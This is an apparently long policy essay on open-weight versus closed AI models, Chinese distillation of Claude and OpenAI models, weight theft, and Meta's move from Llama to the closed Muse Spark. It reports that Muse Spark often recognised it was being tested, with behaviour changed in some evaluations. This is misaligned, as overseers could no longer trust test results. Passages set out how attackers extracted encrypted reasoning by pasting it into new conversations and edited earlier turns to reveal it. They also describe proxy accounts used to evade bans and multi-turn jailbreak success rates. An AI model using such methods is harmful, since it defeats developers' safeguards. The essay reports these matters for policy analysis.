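The gap between American and Chinese developers was wider among the largest models. In most months of 2026, the largest open model from an American developer had fewer than 130 billion parameters, while the largest Chinese one had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion. More parameters do not guarantee a better model, but a startup that wanted to build on a very large open model had mostly Chinese ones to choose from. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* cites Cursor as one of many American startups that depend on Chinese models for this reason. The House committees found that the top American open-weight model ranked tenth in a recent independent comparison, behind six Chinese ones.

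This supports a modest version of Zuckerberg's claim, that developers will use somebody else's models if American companies do not publish competitive ones. Usage data cannot show whether the United States would have been better off if OpenAI and Anthropic had published their best models, because no American company tried this between 2024 and 2026. Publishing them might have kept American developers in the lead, but it would also have given Chinese companies models that were months ahead of their own.

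The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that American fear of open models cedes ground to China. It notes that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day after the Commerce Department shut off access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Customers who lose access to a closed model have good reason to want one that nobody can withdraw. But Chinese models had taken the lead almost a year earlier, so the shutoff can only have added to existing demand.

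### What China gains when the weights run on American machines

Airbnb's use of Qwen gives Alibaba no revenue and normally no data. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, argued that safety depends on who owns and operates the server, according to Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate*. The House committees agreed that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. The National Intelligence Law requires Chinese developers to assist their government's intelligence work, as War on the Rocks points out, but Alibaba cannot hand over conversations it does not receive.

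The government could still have influence through the weights themselves, by pressing a developer to change how a model behaves before release. Every copy would then include the change. The committees cited researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects. This could be an unintended by-product of training a model to avoid those subjects. Either way, a company that builds on such a model may pass the fault on to customers who, like Cursor's at first, don't know where the model came from.

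China also decides what it releases next. In July 2026, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, discussed a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to their best models, possibly by banning their publication. Under such limits, American companies could keep the models they had downloaded, but these would gradually fall behind newer ones. The House committees add that some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, much as Meta's did.

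The committees compare this to Huawei, whose equipment small American phone companies bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment. The comparison seems too pessimistic for companies that know which models they are running. DoorDash expects its most difficult case to take six months, and Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. The comparison fits better for companies that unknowingly bought a product containing a Chinese model, because they would have to find the model before replacing it.

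The Chinese government may gain more from Qwen's use outside the United States. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* lists the government's aims as protecting China against American restrictions on computing, developing the domestic chip industry and spreading Chinese technical standards in poorer countries. American companies that run Qwen on American servers contribute little to the first two. Rai reported that Alibaba also sells Qwen through its cloud service to businesses in Southeast Asia and Africa. Those customers depend on Alibaba to keep the service running.

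An article in Lawfare argues that the larger prize is supplying the models everyone else builds on, and that this position grows stronger the longer a country holds it. Llama's history casts some doubt on this. On OpenRouter, where customers can switch models by editing one setting, Llama's share fell from its recorded peak to zero in seven months. Llama did better among developers who had modified it, and still accounted for about a tenth of new derivatives a year after Llama 4. Chinese models could lose casual users just as quickly if American companies published better models, but companies that have built products on Qwen would probably take longer to switch.

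## How American models reached Chinese developers

American companies build on Qwen and Kimi, but Chinese developers have also drawn on American models. They can download weights that an American company has published, steal weights it keeps private, or pay for access to a closed model and train their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. In his letter, Zuckerberg gives theft as the reason that keeping models closed will not work. There is much more public evidence of downloading and distillation than of theft.

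### ChatBIT and other uses of published weights

In June 2024, a month before the letter, six researchers from three Chinese institutions published a paper describing ChatBIT, a chatbot for military use. Two of the institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Reuters reported on the paper that November, in an article Dawn republished as *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024). Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation told Reuters it was the first substantial evidence that PLA experts had been systematically trying to use open models, especially Meta's.

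The team built ChatBIT by fine-tuning Llama 2 13B, a model with 13 billion parameters that Meta had published in July 2023, on 100,000 military dialogue records. They wanted it to process intelligence and give commanders reliable information, and hoped to use it later for strategic planning and simulation training. They wrote that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were about 90% as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, but did not explain how they measured performance or say whether anyone had put the model into service. Reuters could not confirm its abilities.

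Llama's licence bans military use and espionage. Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorised and broke these terms. But Meta could do little about it because the researchers already had the files.

Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. The comparison is misleading because Meta had already paid for the original training, and fine-tuning needs far less data.

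A Meta spokesperson also said that the alleged role of "a single, and outdated, version" of an American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. Besides ChatBIT, Reuters found a paper by two researchers at a state-owned aircraft maker who used Llama 2 to train strategies for electronic warfare, and another on using Llama to process police data. But Meta was probably right that Llama 2 13B did not matter much. It was far weaker than the best closed models, and Alibaba had published models of a similar size by the time the ChatBIT paper appeared. The case is strong evidence that a licence cannot keep published weights away from a foreign military, but it does little to show that the military gained an important ability from them.

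#### The Wynn-Williams testimony

In April 2025, Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook (now Meta), told a Senate subcommittee that the company had briefed Chinese officials on AI and other technologies starting in 2015, and that those briefings had led directly to the Chinese military's use of Llama. She also said that Llama had contributed to DeepSeek's progress. Meta called her testimony false and said that it does not operate its services in China.

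Some of what she described is established. Researchers tied to the PLA adapted Llama 2, and DeepSeek used Llama as the base for R1-Distill-Llama-70B. DeepSeek made that model by training Llama on the outputs of its own R1, so the model is not evidence that R1 came from Llama. Neither project needed anything from Meta beyond the published files. No public evidence connects either project to the briefings, which by her account began more than seven years before the first Llama model.

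### Theft of weights

The best-known study of the threat, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) from the American research institute RAND, identifies 38 ways to steal a developer's weights. It defines five levels of security, from stopping amateurs to stopping the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND judged that developers could not yet reach the top level and would need government help to do so. This supports Zuckerberg's remark that most technology companies are far from secure against a determined state.

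But RAND studied what attackers could do rather than what they have done. It also recommended practical improvements, such as storing weights on fewer machines and giving fewer employees access to them. If these work, theft becomes slower and less certain, which undermines the argument that keeping models closed is pointless.

No developer, court or government has publicly shown that China stole the weights of a frontier model. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom an American jury convicted in January 2026, took files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. Those files could help a Chinese company build a data centre, but they do not contain a model it could run. The first LLaMA model did leak in 2023, but somebody posted it publicly after Meta had shared it with researchers.

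A successful theft might stay secret, since the thief would want to hide it and the victim might never notice. But according to Anthropic, Chinese companies have gone to great trouble to collect Claude's answers through false accounts. If they had Claude's weights, they could generate as many answers as they liked on their own machines, so they probably did not have the weights. An intelligence agency might still have stolen the weights without sharing them.

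### Distillation through paid access

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so developers there have to hide who they are to use it. They often use proxy services, which open thousands of accounts under false identities and resell the access. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

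In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of another 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, through more than 25,000 accounts, as reported in Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Its September report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), gave much larger numbers:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
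|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Alibaba's June and September figures overlap, so they cannot be added together. Also, not every exchange is a new training example. Zhipu, for instance, used most of its requests over one ten-day period to clean up answers it had already collected.

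Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own, according to Anthropic. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the exchanges to train its models. One customer, whom Anthropic judged likely to be affiliated with the PLA, asked Kimi to analyse surveillance footage of one person from cameras in Chengdu, and Moonshot forwarded the request to Claude. Claude therefore did work for a probable military user in China even though it is a closed model. Because it is closed, however, Anthropic could see the request, whereas Meta could not see requests to ChatBIT.

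Other American companies have made similar complaints. Google reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to Gemini, and OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek had used disguised methods to copy American models, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. In April 2026, the White House accused China in a memo of an industrial-scale campaign that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts, ASIS International reported.

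The FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA followed in September with a warning that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the agencies dated the earliest activity, by DeepSeek, to at least late 2024. That activity could have influenced R1, which DeepSeek published in January 2025, but the date alone does not show that it did.

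#### Recovering hidden reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is valuable training material because it shows each step, so closed developers usually hide it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* explains that OpenAI sends the reasoning to the customer's software as an encrypted block. The software returns the block with the next request, so the model can continue its work without OpenAI storing the reasoning.

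Attackers copied the encrypted block into a new conversation and asked the model to write out its contents in plain text. OpenAI's own system decrypted the block, so the attackers did not have to break the encryption. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says that nobody broke into the company's databases or users' stored conversations.

OpenAI saw 16,000 requests that fit this pattern on 24 and 25 July 2026, from about 4,000 users. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI said it had stopped the campaign, according to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026). Anthropic accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of using the same method on Claude.

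Independent researchers confirmed that a model's encrypted reasoning could be extracted. They gave a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company, which wrote it out. They tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July. After the companies acknowledged the researchers' report, the same attacks no longer worked.

### How strong the accusations are

In February, Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from IP addresses, the technical data attached to requests, the infrastructure they used and, in some cases, reports from other firms. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, matched data from Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with that company's published product plans. Exame reported that the accounts linked to Alibaba used the same instruction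 to make Claude write out its reasoning. The shared instruction shows that the accounts were working together but doesn't identify who ran them.

Anthropic described this evidence without releasing the underlying records, so outsiders mostly have to trust its account. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, because the accused companies compete with it and because it supports export controls, which it says the campaigns help justify.

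OpenAI has published less. It said people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity, but gave no technical evidence and told Johnson it was withholding further information for security reasons. Tom's Hardware noted that OpenAI also did not say how many users had links to Moonshot or how many attempts succeeded. OpenAI was not sure that all the activity was connected, and some of the earliest requests might have come from the independent researchers, who were running their tests at about the same time.

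The two companies' accounts partly support each other, since both describe Moonshot extracting encrypted reasoning. But American developers share information about such campaigns, and OpenAI made its accusation 20 days after Anthropic's September report, so OpenAI may not have reached its conclusion fully independently.

Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation. It told Chinese media that the improvements came from changes to the model's architecture, according to VOA. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said at the time that it was "too early" to judge whether Moonshot had copied from his company's models, Tom's Hardware reported. Moonshot's denial came before the detailed accusations of September. Moonshot may also have collected Claude's answers even if K3's gains came mainly from its architecture.

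A May 2026 paper from Fudan University in Shanghai objected that American companies were presenting distillation, a widely accepted industry technique, as theft and a threat to national security. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method but objects to the lack of permission and the false accounts, which the general defence of distillation does not address.

### What copied answers transfer

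A model's weights contain all of its abilities, but a developer who has only the model's answers needs a capable model of its own to train on them. That second model can learn only from what the answers contain, and it may copy the original imperfectly.

If each of the 151 million exchanges in Alibaba's alleged campaign produced 2,000 tokens of text, the total would be about 300 billion tokens. That would cost $6 million at Meta's price of $20 per million tokens of Muse Wonder output. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, 50 times as many. The answers would be far too few to replace pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns its basic abilities, but they would be a very large supply for post-training, the later stage that improves how it performs particular tasks.

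Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that blocking distillation would mainly affect post-training for the smaller releases between flagship models, while the large pretraining runs behind the flagships depend on computing power.

Anthropic reported that in its own research, distilling a frontier model could help give the student model dangerous abilities in biology or hacking, even when the exchanges contained little about either. It attributed this to general reasoning ability, which helps with almost any task. The frontier model's safeguards did not carry over. Anthropic's report gives no figures for this effect, so its size is hard to judge.

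Distillation's contribution to Chinese progress is even harder to measure. Developers typically change a model's architecture, data and training methods between versions, and use more computing power. To isolate the effect of Claude's answers, somebody would have to train the same model without them and compare the two. Only the Chinese developers could do this, and they have little reason to publish the result.

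GLM-5.3 shows how hard it is to tell how much a Chinese model gained from American ones. Anthropic says that before GLM-5.3's release, Zhipu researchers wrote hacking challenges based on public data about software flaws, then collected solutions from another American company's top model. GLM-5.3 did improve at hacking. The copied solutions may have caused much of the improvement, but the challenges would have been useful for training even without an American model.

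Chinese developers also got help from American models without copying them. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to develop training environments and work on model architecture, and Zhipu used it to grade other models' outputs. Counts of exchanges cannot separate these uses from distillation or show how much either helped. Anthropic claimed in February that Chinese developers' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models. That is plausible, but the published counts do not establish it.

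If American companies succeed in blocking distillation and Chinese developers then fall further behind, it would be hard to tell how much distillation had mattered. Chinese developers also face new limits on overseas computing, which could slow them down at the same time.

### Whether developers can stop it

Blocking individual accounts does not work very well. Just Security reported that when Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours. After Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its requests to a second group. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

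A developer can also get Claude's answers without contacting Anthropic. Anthropic reported that SenseTime paid data vendors for records of other people's conversations with Claude. It also accused MiniMax of running a proxy service through a shell company, probably to collect such conversations. Closing an account does not remove answers that a company has already saved.

American developers have therefore tried to make the answers less useful and the access harder to get:

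- Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation and act against all of them together. It can also require users to verify their identity.
- Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training than the full text.
- With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new accounts from editing the earlier parts of a conversation, a common way of tricking Claude into revealing its reasoning.
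- OpenAI fixed the flaw that let users decrypt reasoning in another conversation, and now holds back output that might expose it.

Stricter safeguards seem to have had some effect. Zhipu first tried to extract hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable but gave up because the safeguards made the results worse. Its employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and the other American company's model because they considered the safeguards weaker. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not available to the general public. It may have missed some, but a model with few users should be easier to monitor. One company's safeguards are also limited in what they can achieve, since a distiller can switch, as Zhipu did, to whichever strong model has the weakest protection.

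Blocking one country's users is much harder than blocking everyone. In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

### Whether the leak makes closing useless

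The differences between the three routes matter for judging Zuckerberg's claim:

| Route | What a Chinese developer gets | How soon | Whether the American developer can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | The complete weights | On the day of release | No, once people have downloaded them |
| Theft of weights | The complete weights | Possibly before release, but no public case exists to measure | Partly, through better security, but not after the theft |
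| Distillation | Answers and sometimes reasoning, which it must use to train its own model | Collection can begin within a day of release, but training takes longer | Partly, by blocking access and hiding reasoning, but it cannot recall saved answers |

Zuckerberg was right that closed American models would leak to China, and the leak is large if Anthropic's account is even roughly accurate. But the models have leaked mainly through the sale of access, and his letter's argument about theft remains unproven.

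Keeping a model's weights closed still gave some protection. Chinese developers who distilled Claude had to build their own models, and the best of these were generally four to eight months behind the American frontier in 2026. If Anthropic had published the weights, these developers could have built on Claude itself from the first day. Keeping the weights closed also let Anthropic detect the distillation campaigns and make later ones harder, which Meta could not do with Llama 2 because it had released the weights.

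DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone can use whatever those models have learned from Claude, usually with weaker safeguards. Keeping American models closed therefore delays attackers' access to these capabilities by only some months. American companies could probably lengthen the delay by selling their best models to fewer customers, but they would lose revenue, and the startups and universities that Zuckerberg worried about would be among the first to lose access.

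## What Meta did with its own models

Chinese developers obtained American models by downloading Llama and by buying access to closed models such as Claude. Meta now supplies models in both ways. Since Zuckerberg's letter of July 2024, it has published more weights, kept its best models on its own servers and begun to charge for them. These decisions show how far Meta acted on its argument once it had more to lose by publishing, but they don't show whether open release is safe.

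### Defence agencies and an American standard

On 4 November 2024, three days after Reuters reported on ChatBIT, Meta said that American defence and national security agencies and contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir could use Llama. This was an exception to Meta's use policy, which bans military work.

The exception fitted the letter's advice that the American government and its allies should benefit first from new models. It also corrected an imbalance, because the ban had restricted American agencies, which generally respect licences, but had not stopped the researchers behind ChatBIT. But anyone could already download the same files, so the exception gave the American military no head start, and any advantage had to come from the contractors' skill in using Llama.

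In January 2025, days after DeepSeek published R1, Zuckerberg told investors that there would be an open-source standard for AI and that it should be American, for national advantage. His argument depends on somebody publishing good models whatever American companies do, which R1 had just made plausible. It is stronger than the argument about theft because it would hold even if American companies protected their weights perfectly. It also requires more of Meta, which would have to keep publishing models good enough for developers to choose, but fourteen months later Meta launched its best model as a closed one.

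### The rules for withholding a model

Mowshowitz complained in 2024 that Zuckerberg never said at what level of capability Meta would stop publishing its models. Meta gave a partial answer in February 2025 with its Frontier AI Framework, which sorted models by how much they could help someone cause a catastrophe through hacking or with chemical or biological weapons. If a model reached the "high" level, Meta would limit access inside the company and delay the release until it had reduced the risk to moderate, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta acknowledges 'critical risk' AI systems that are too dangerous to develop*. At the "critical" level, Meta would stop development and restrict access to a few experts.

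The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, called this a refreshing concession from a company that had campaigned hard for open-source AI. It pointed out that Meta had already promised at an international summit in Seoul to set such limits. It also criticised the framework for covering only deliberate misuse and ignoring what AI agents might do by themselves.

Meta replaced the document on 7 April 2026, the day before it launched Muse Spark. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* adds the loss of human control over AI as a risk and changes what happens at each level:

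| Level of risk before safeguards | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | Release | Deploy |
| High | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Critical | Stop | Develop with mitigations |

The change at the high level is smaller than it looks, because the first version already allowed a release once Meta had reduced the risk. The change at the critical level matters more. Meta also changed the main test for reaching the upper levels from whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack to whether it would "substantially contribute" to one. More models should therefore reach these levels, but the consequences of reaching them should be milder.

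For open-weight releases, the new rules address several earlier criticisms. Meta says it will test a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and train it further in the dangerous subject to estimate the most it could do, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It will also assume that attackers can retrain the model. If Meta publishes the weights of a model it previously kept closed, it must update its safety report.

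Meta also partly solves the problem of a baseline that rises with each release. It counts an outcome as a new catastrophic risk only if people could not bring it about with existing tools and no general-purpose AI, so a new model does not look harmless just because earlier models had the same capabilities. But in the document's definition of uplift studies, the comparison group may use existing AI models, which would hide any danger those models already pose.

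Safeguards are the weak point for open release. In Meta's example of an acceptable result for biology, the model refuses or answers safely at least 80% of the time on a set of hazardous questions, and at least 40% of the time when testers use a typical range of attacks. Up to 60% of the requests made with those attacks could then get through. Meta cannot add monitoring or bans for an open-weight model, and users can remove the refusals themselves.

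### Llama 4 and the letter of July 2025

Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, disappointed developers and damaged Meta's credibility. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions of the model to raise its scores on some benchmarks, while the public version did worse. Critics also alleged that Meta had trained Llama 4 on benchmark answers, which a Meta executive at the time said was "simply not true" (Fortune, 2026).

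The episode mildly supports Zuckerberg's argument about scrutiny. Anyone could download the public version and test its performance instead of relying on Meta's charts. With a closed model, outsiders have more trouble telling whether the version they use is the one the developer tested.

Meta then rebuilt its AI operation. In June 2025, it spent $14.3 billion on 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead the work, according to *Life After Llama*. It also offered some researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and spending on this scale made it harder to release the resulting models for free.

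On 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg published a letter titled *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that Meta wanted to share the benefits of superintelligence as broadly as possible, but that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns, so the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He was now treating safety as a reason Meta might not release a model openly, whereas in 2024 he had presented open release as the safer option.

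The two positions are compatible if the danger grows with a model's abilities, and Zuckerberg had already accepted in 2024 that AI might one day help individuals create entirely new harms. But in his 2025 letter he did not specify which abilities, or what level of them, would make a model too dangerous to publish. In 2024 he had also written that keeping American models closed would only disadvantage the United States, but in the letter he did not mention China or weigh that disadvantage against the need for caution.

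### The closed Muse Spark

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 in its own app and website. Only selected partners could try the model through an API, which lets software send requests to a model. Fortune (2026) observed that this made Muse Spark even more restricted than rivals' paid models. Meta said it hoped to open-source future versions. Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

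Developers who had built products on Llama were worried. They could keep the models they had downloaded, but could no longer count on getting better ones. Osmani, who writes about software development, found that many people felt the decision as a loss. He hoped Meta would reconsider, but thought competition, safety and regulation gave it reason to be cautious.

#### What Meta's safety tests found

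Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* concludes that the model probably reached the high risk level for chemistry and biology before safeguards. The evaluators could not rule out that an unprotected version would materially help someone carry out an attack. Meta lowered its estimate to moderate after training the model to refuse dangerous requests, detecting users who kept trying and monitoring behaviour over time. The last two measures work only when the model runs on Meta's servers, which is a safety reason not to publish the weights.

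The same report also weakens that reason. Meta tested whether models could help with the main obstacles to a chemical or biological attack, and compared Muse Spark with three open-weight models that it did not name. These are the scores, in per cent, and a higher score means more dangerous ability:

| Test | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
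| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Carrying out an operation | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

Anyone could already download model A, which did better than Muse Spark on biology and equally well on operations. Publishing Muse Spark would therefore have added some marginal risk in chemistry and little elsewhere. But Meta's own framework compares a model with a world without general-purpose AI, and by that standard Muse Spark was dangerous regardless of what was already available. Whether Meta had a good safety reason for not publishing it depends on which baseline is used, and in 2024 Zuckerberg had argued for comparing models with what people could already find.

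In April, Meta had much less reason to withhold the model over its hacking ability. Muse Spark solved 65.4% of the challenges in Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, on its first attempt, compared with 93.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Irregular's *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, an outside evaluation, found that the model solved four of six hard or expert-level tasks at least once but could not complete a full attack. Three months later, Meta said in its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) that it could no longer rule out high risk in hacking as well as in chemistry and biology, again before safeguards were applied.

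When another AI model argued with Muse Spark, the closed version, over several turns to make it break Meta's rules, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 31.7% against Claude Opus 4.6 and 37.6% against GPT-5.4. However, Muse Spark resisted such attacks better than any other tested model when they concerned hacking.

Meta also reported that its model recognised it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had seen. Such a model could appear safer than it is if it behaves well only in tests. Meta found that this awareness affected behaviour in three of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous abilities.

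#### Help from Chinese open models

In December 2025, Bloomberg reported that Meta was using other companies' open-weight models, including Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen, to train its next model. If this is right, Meta used a Chinese open model while developing a closed American one. That would illustrate the benefit Zuckerberg attributed to open release, that developers can build on what others publish. It would also mean that a foreign competitor benefited without having to publish anything in return, which is what critics of open American models fear Chinese companies will do. Bloomberg's report does not show how much Qwen contributed to Muse Spark's abilities.

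#### Safety or money

In 2024, Zuckerberg said Meta could give Llama away because it did not make its money by selling access to models. That stopped being entirely true in July 2026, when Meta launched Muse Spark 1.1 with the Meta Model API, which *Meta Sparks A Price War* describes as the company's first paid access to its models. The Decoder had remarked at the April launch that Meta's enormous AI spending would have to start paying for itself. By July, Meta expected up to $145 billion in AI-related investment that year, according to ETV Bharat's *Muse Wonder* (2026).

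The timing supports the prediction that Meta would become less willing to publish its best model once it had something to sell, but it does not prove that money was the main reason. In April, Muse Spark was both Meta's most valuable model and the one Meta considered most dangerous, so concern about either revenue or safety alone might have led to the same decision.

A valuable model that posed little danger would be a better test of Meta's motives. Muse Image, which Meta sells through its API at one cent an image, comes fairly close because an image generator is of little use for making weapons. But Meta could still cite the fake sexual imagery that people make with open image models as a reason to keep Muse Image closed. The pattern of releases can't separate the motives, though internal records of the decision might.

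Commercial interests can also favour openness. When Meta returned to open release in August, Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2 on tap* attributed the change to the rising cost of running AI and businesses' wish to control their own models. Fortune (2026) suggested that Meta wanted to regain momentum, reassure investors and distinguish itself from rivals. Whether a model is open or closed therefore does not by itself show whether the company acted out of principle or greed.

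### The essay of August 2026 compared with the letter

"The Future is for Everyone" is much longer than the 2024 letter and covers jobs, data centres and control of superintelligence as well as open models. On the subjects they share, Zuckerberg kept some of his 2024 arguments, changed others and left out two important ones.

| Subject | July 2024 letter | August 2026 essay |
|---|---|---|
| Scrutiny | More people examining open software find more flaws | The same, and users can easily upgrade |
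| Defenders | More compute than attackers, with similar models | More compute and sometimes better models |
| Baseline for misuse | What people can find with a search engine | Not mentioned |
| Why closing fails | China would steal the models | Theft not mentioned; closing concentrates power |
| Release decisions | No procedure | Meta's board approves the safety criteria |
| Chips | Export controls not mentioned | Export controls should continue |

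In 2024, Zuckerberg's argument about misuse relied heavily on comparing models with search engines, and his argument about China on the claim that models are easy to steal because they fit on a thumb drive. By August 2026, Zhang's trial had weakened the first point, and no public case of theft had confirmed the second. Zuckerberg does not say why he dropped either point.

His case now rests mainly on the balance of power. He imagines that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when wrong, but that justice would improve if everyone had one. The comparison suits contests in which both sides can respond to each other. It is less convincing for a biological attack, because the victims might have an equally capable model and still have no vaccine.

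#### Access instead of weights

In 2024, Zuckerberg wanted people to be able to download leading models. In Meta's 2026 essay, he wants everyone to have access to superintelligence, through free or affordable services as well as open models, and he promises to release only "some" open-source models. A closed model with billions of users would meet most of the new goal, but it would not give users the independence he emphasised in 2024, since Meta could still change the model, raise the price or withdraw it.

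He offers one substitute, a planned private mode for Meta's AI agents in which not even the company could see what users do. This would protect people from surveillance by Meta or a government, a danger the 2024 letter hardly addressed. But it could also remove some of the advantage of a closed model, because Meta relies on monitoring to keep Muse Spark's risk down. Unless the safeguards run inside the private mode, a user planning an attack there would be almost as hard to notice as one running a model on their own computer.

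#### China, chips and distillation

Zuckerberg now writes that innovations spread within months, that even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable" and that policies delaying American releases by a month could put American leadership at risk. In 2024, he said that publishing a given Llama model did not give away a massive advantage. These views are consistent if Meta publishes only models that have already fallen behind, but not if it publishes the best American model, because that would give rivals its entire lead on the first day.

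His support for chip export controls has a similar implication. He says the controls have slowed foreign developers. A developer short of chips would gain a lot from a strong published model, because it could skip the most expensive part of training. The controls are therefore a reason to hold back models better than China's own, but they give little reason to hold back a model that Chinese developers have already matched.

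In the essay, Zuckerberg defends distillation, arguing that people should be free to learn from anything they can observe and that the United States cannot lead in open source if it restricts this. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI* (2026) contrasts his position with that of Anthropic and OpenAI, which have lobbied the government for help against large-scale distillation.

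His principle does not clearly cover the false accounts and extracted reasoning that Anthropic objects to. Meta also has an interest in the question, because a company trying to catch up gains more than the leaders do from learning from others' models, and Meta reportedly trained on several.

Zuckerberg opposes restrictions on foreign open models because he thinks they would leave Americans with worse AI and concentrate power. He would rather make American open models the best in the world, which he says requires easing the restrictions on training data that American developers face. This position is consistent with the confidence in open competition he expressed in his 2024 letter, and in taking it he also acknowledges that American open models were no longer the best.

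#### What he concedes about biology

Zuckerberg calls for "additional humility" about biological and chemical weapons because history offers little guide to the risk. He observes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have seldom done so, perhaps because it is less profitable than hacking. He recommends controlling the production and distribution of dangerous materials and approving treatments faster. Hong's laboratory trial gives this some support, since novices with AI still struggled with the practical work.

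He adds that if harmful examples begin to appear, Meta and others should change their strategy. This could work for a closed model, which Meta can restrict the same day, but for an open-weight model the change would affect only later releases. His concession therefore supports more caution with published weights than with hosted models, though he does not distinguish between the two.

#### Who decides

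In the essay, Zuckerberg says neither he nor anyone else should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence. Meta's board will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them. Under the April 2026 framework, the chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk made that decision, so the board adds a check from outside the AI division.

The strength of this check is not yet clear. Zuckerberg acknowledges that he controls Meta, so directors who blocked an important release would be opposing the person with the most power over their positions. The board can also approve lenient criteria. The arrangement would be more convincing if Meta published the criteria and the board's findings for each model.

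### Muse Glimmer, Muse Spark Open and Wonder

Muse Glimmer, which Meta published with the essay, was a cautious return to open weights. It is much weaker than the largest models, so publishing it gave away little. It is small enough to run on a home computer, and Meta presents it as a model for personal agents, which need deep access to a user's schedule, messages and files. Keeping that information on one's own machine is one of the best reasons to use an open-weight model.

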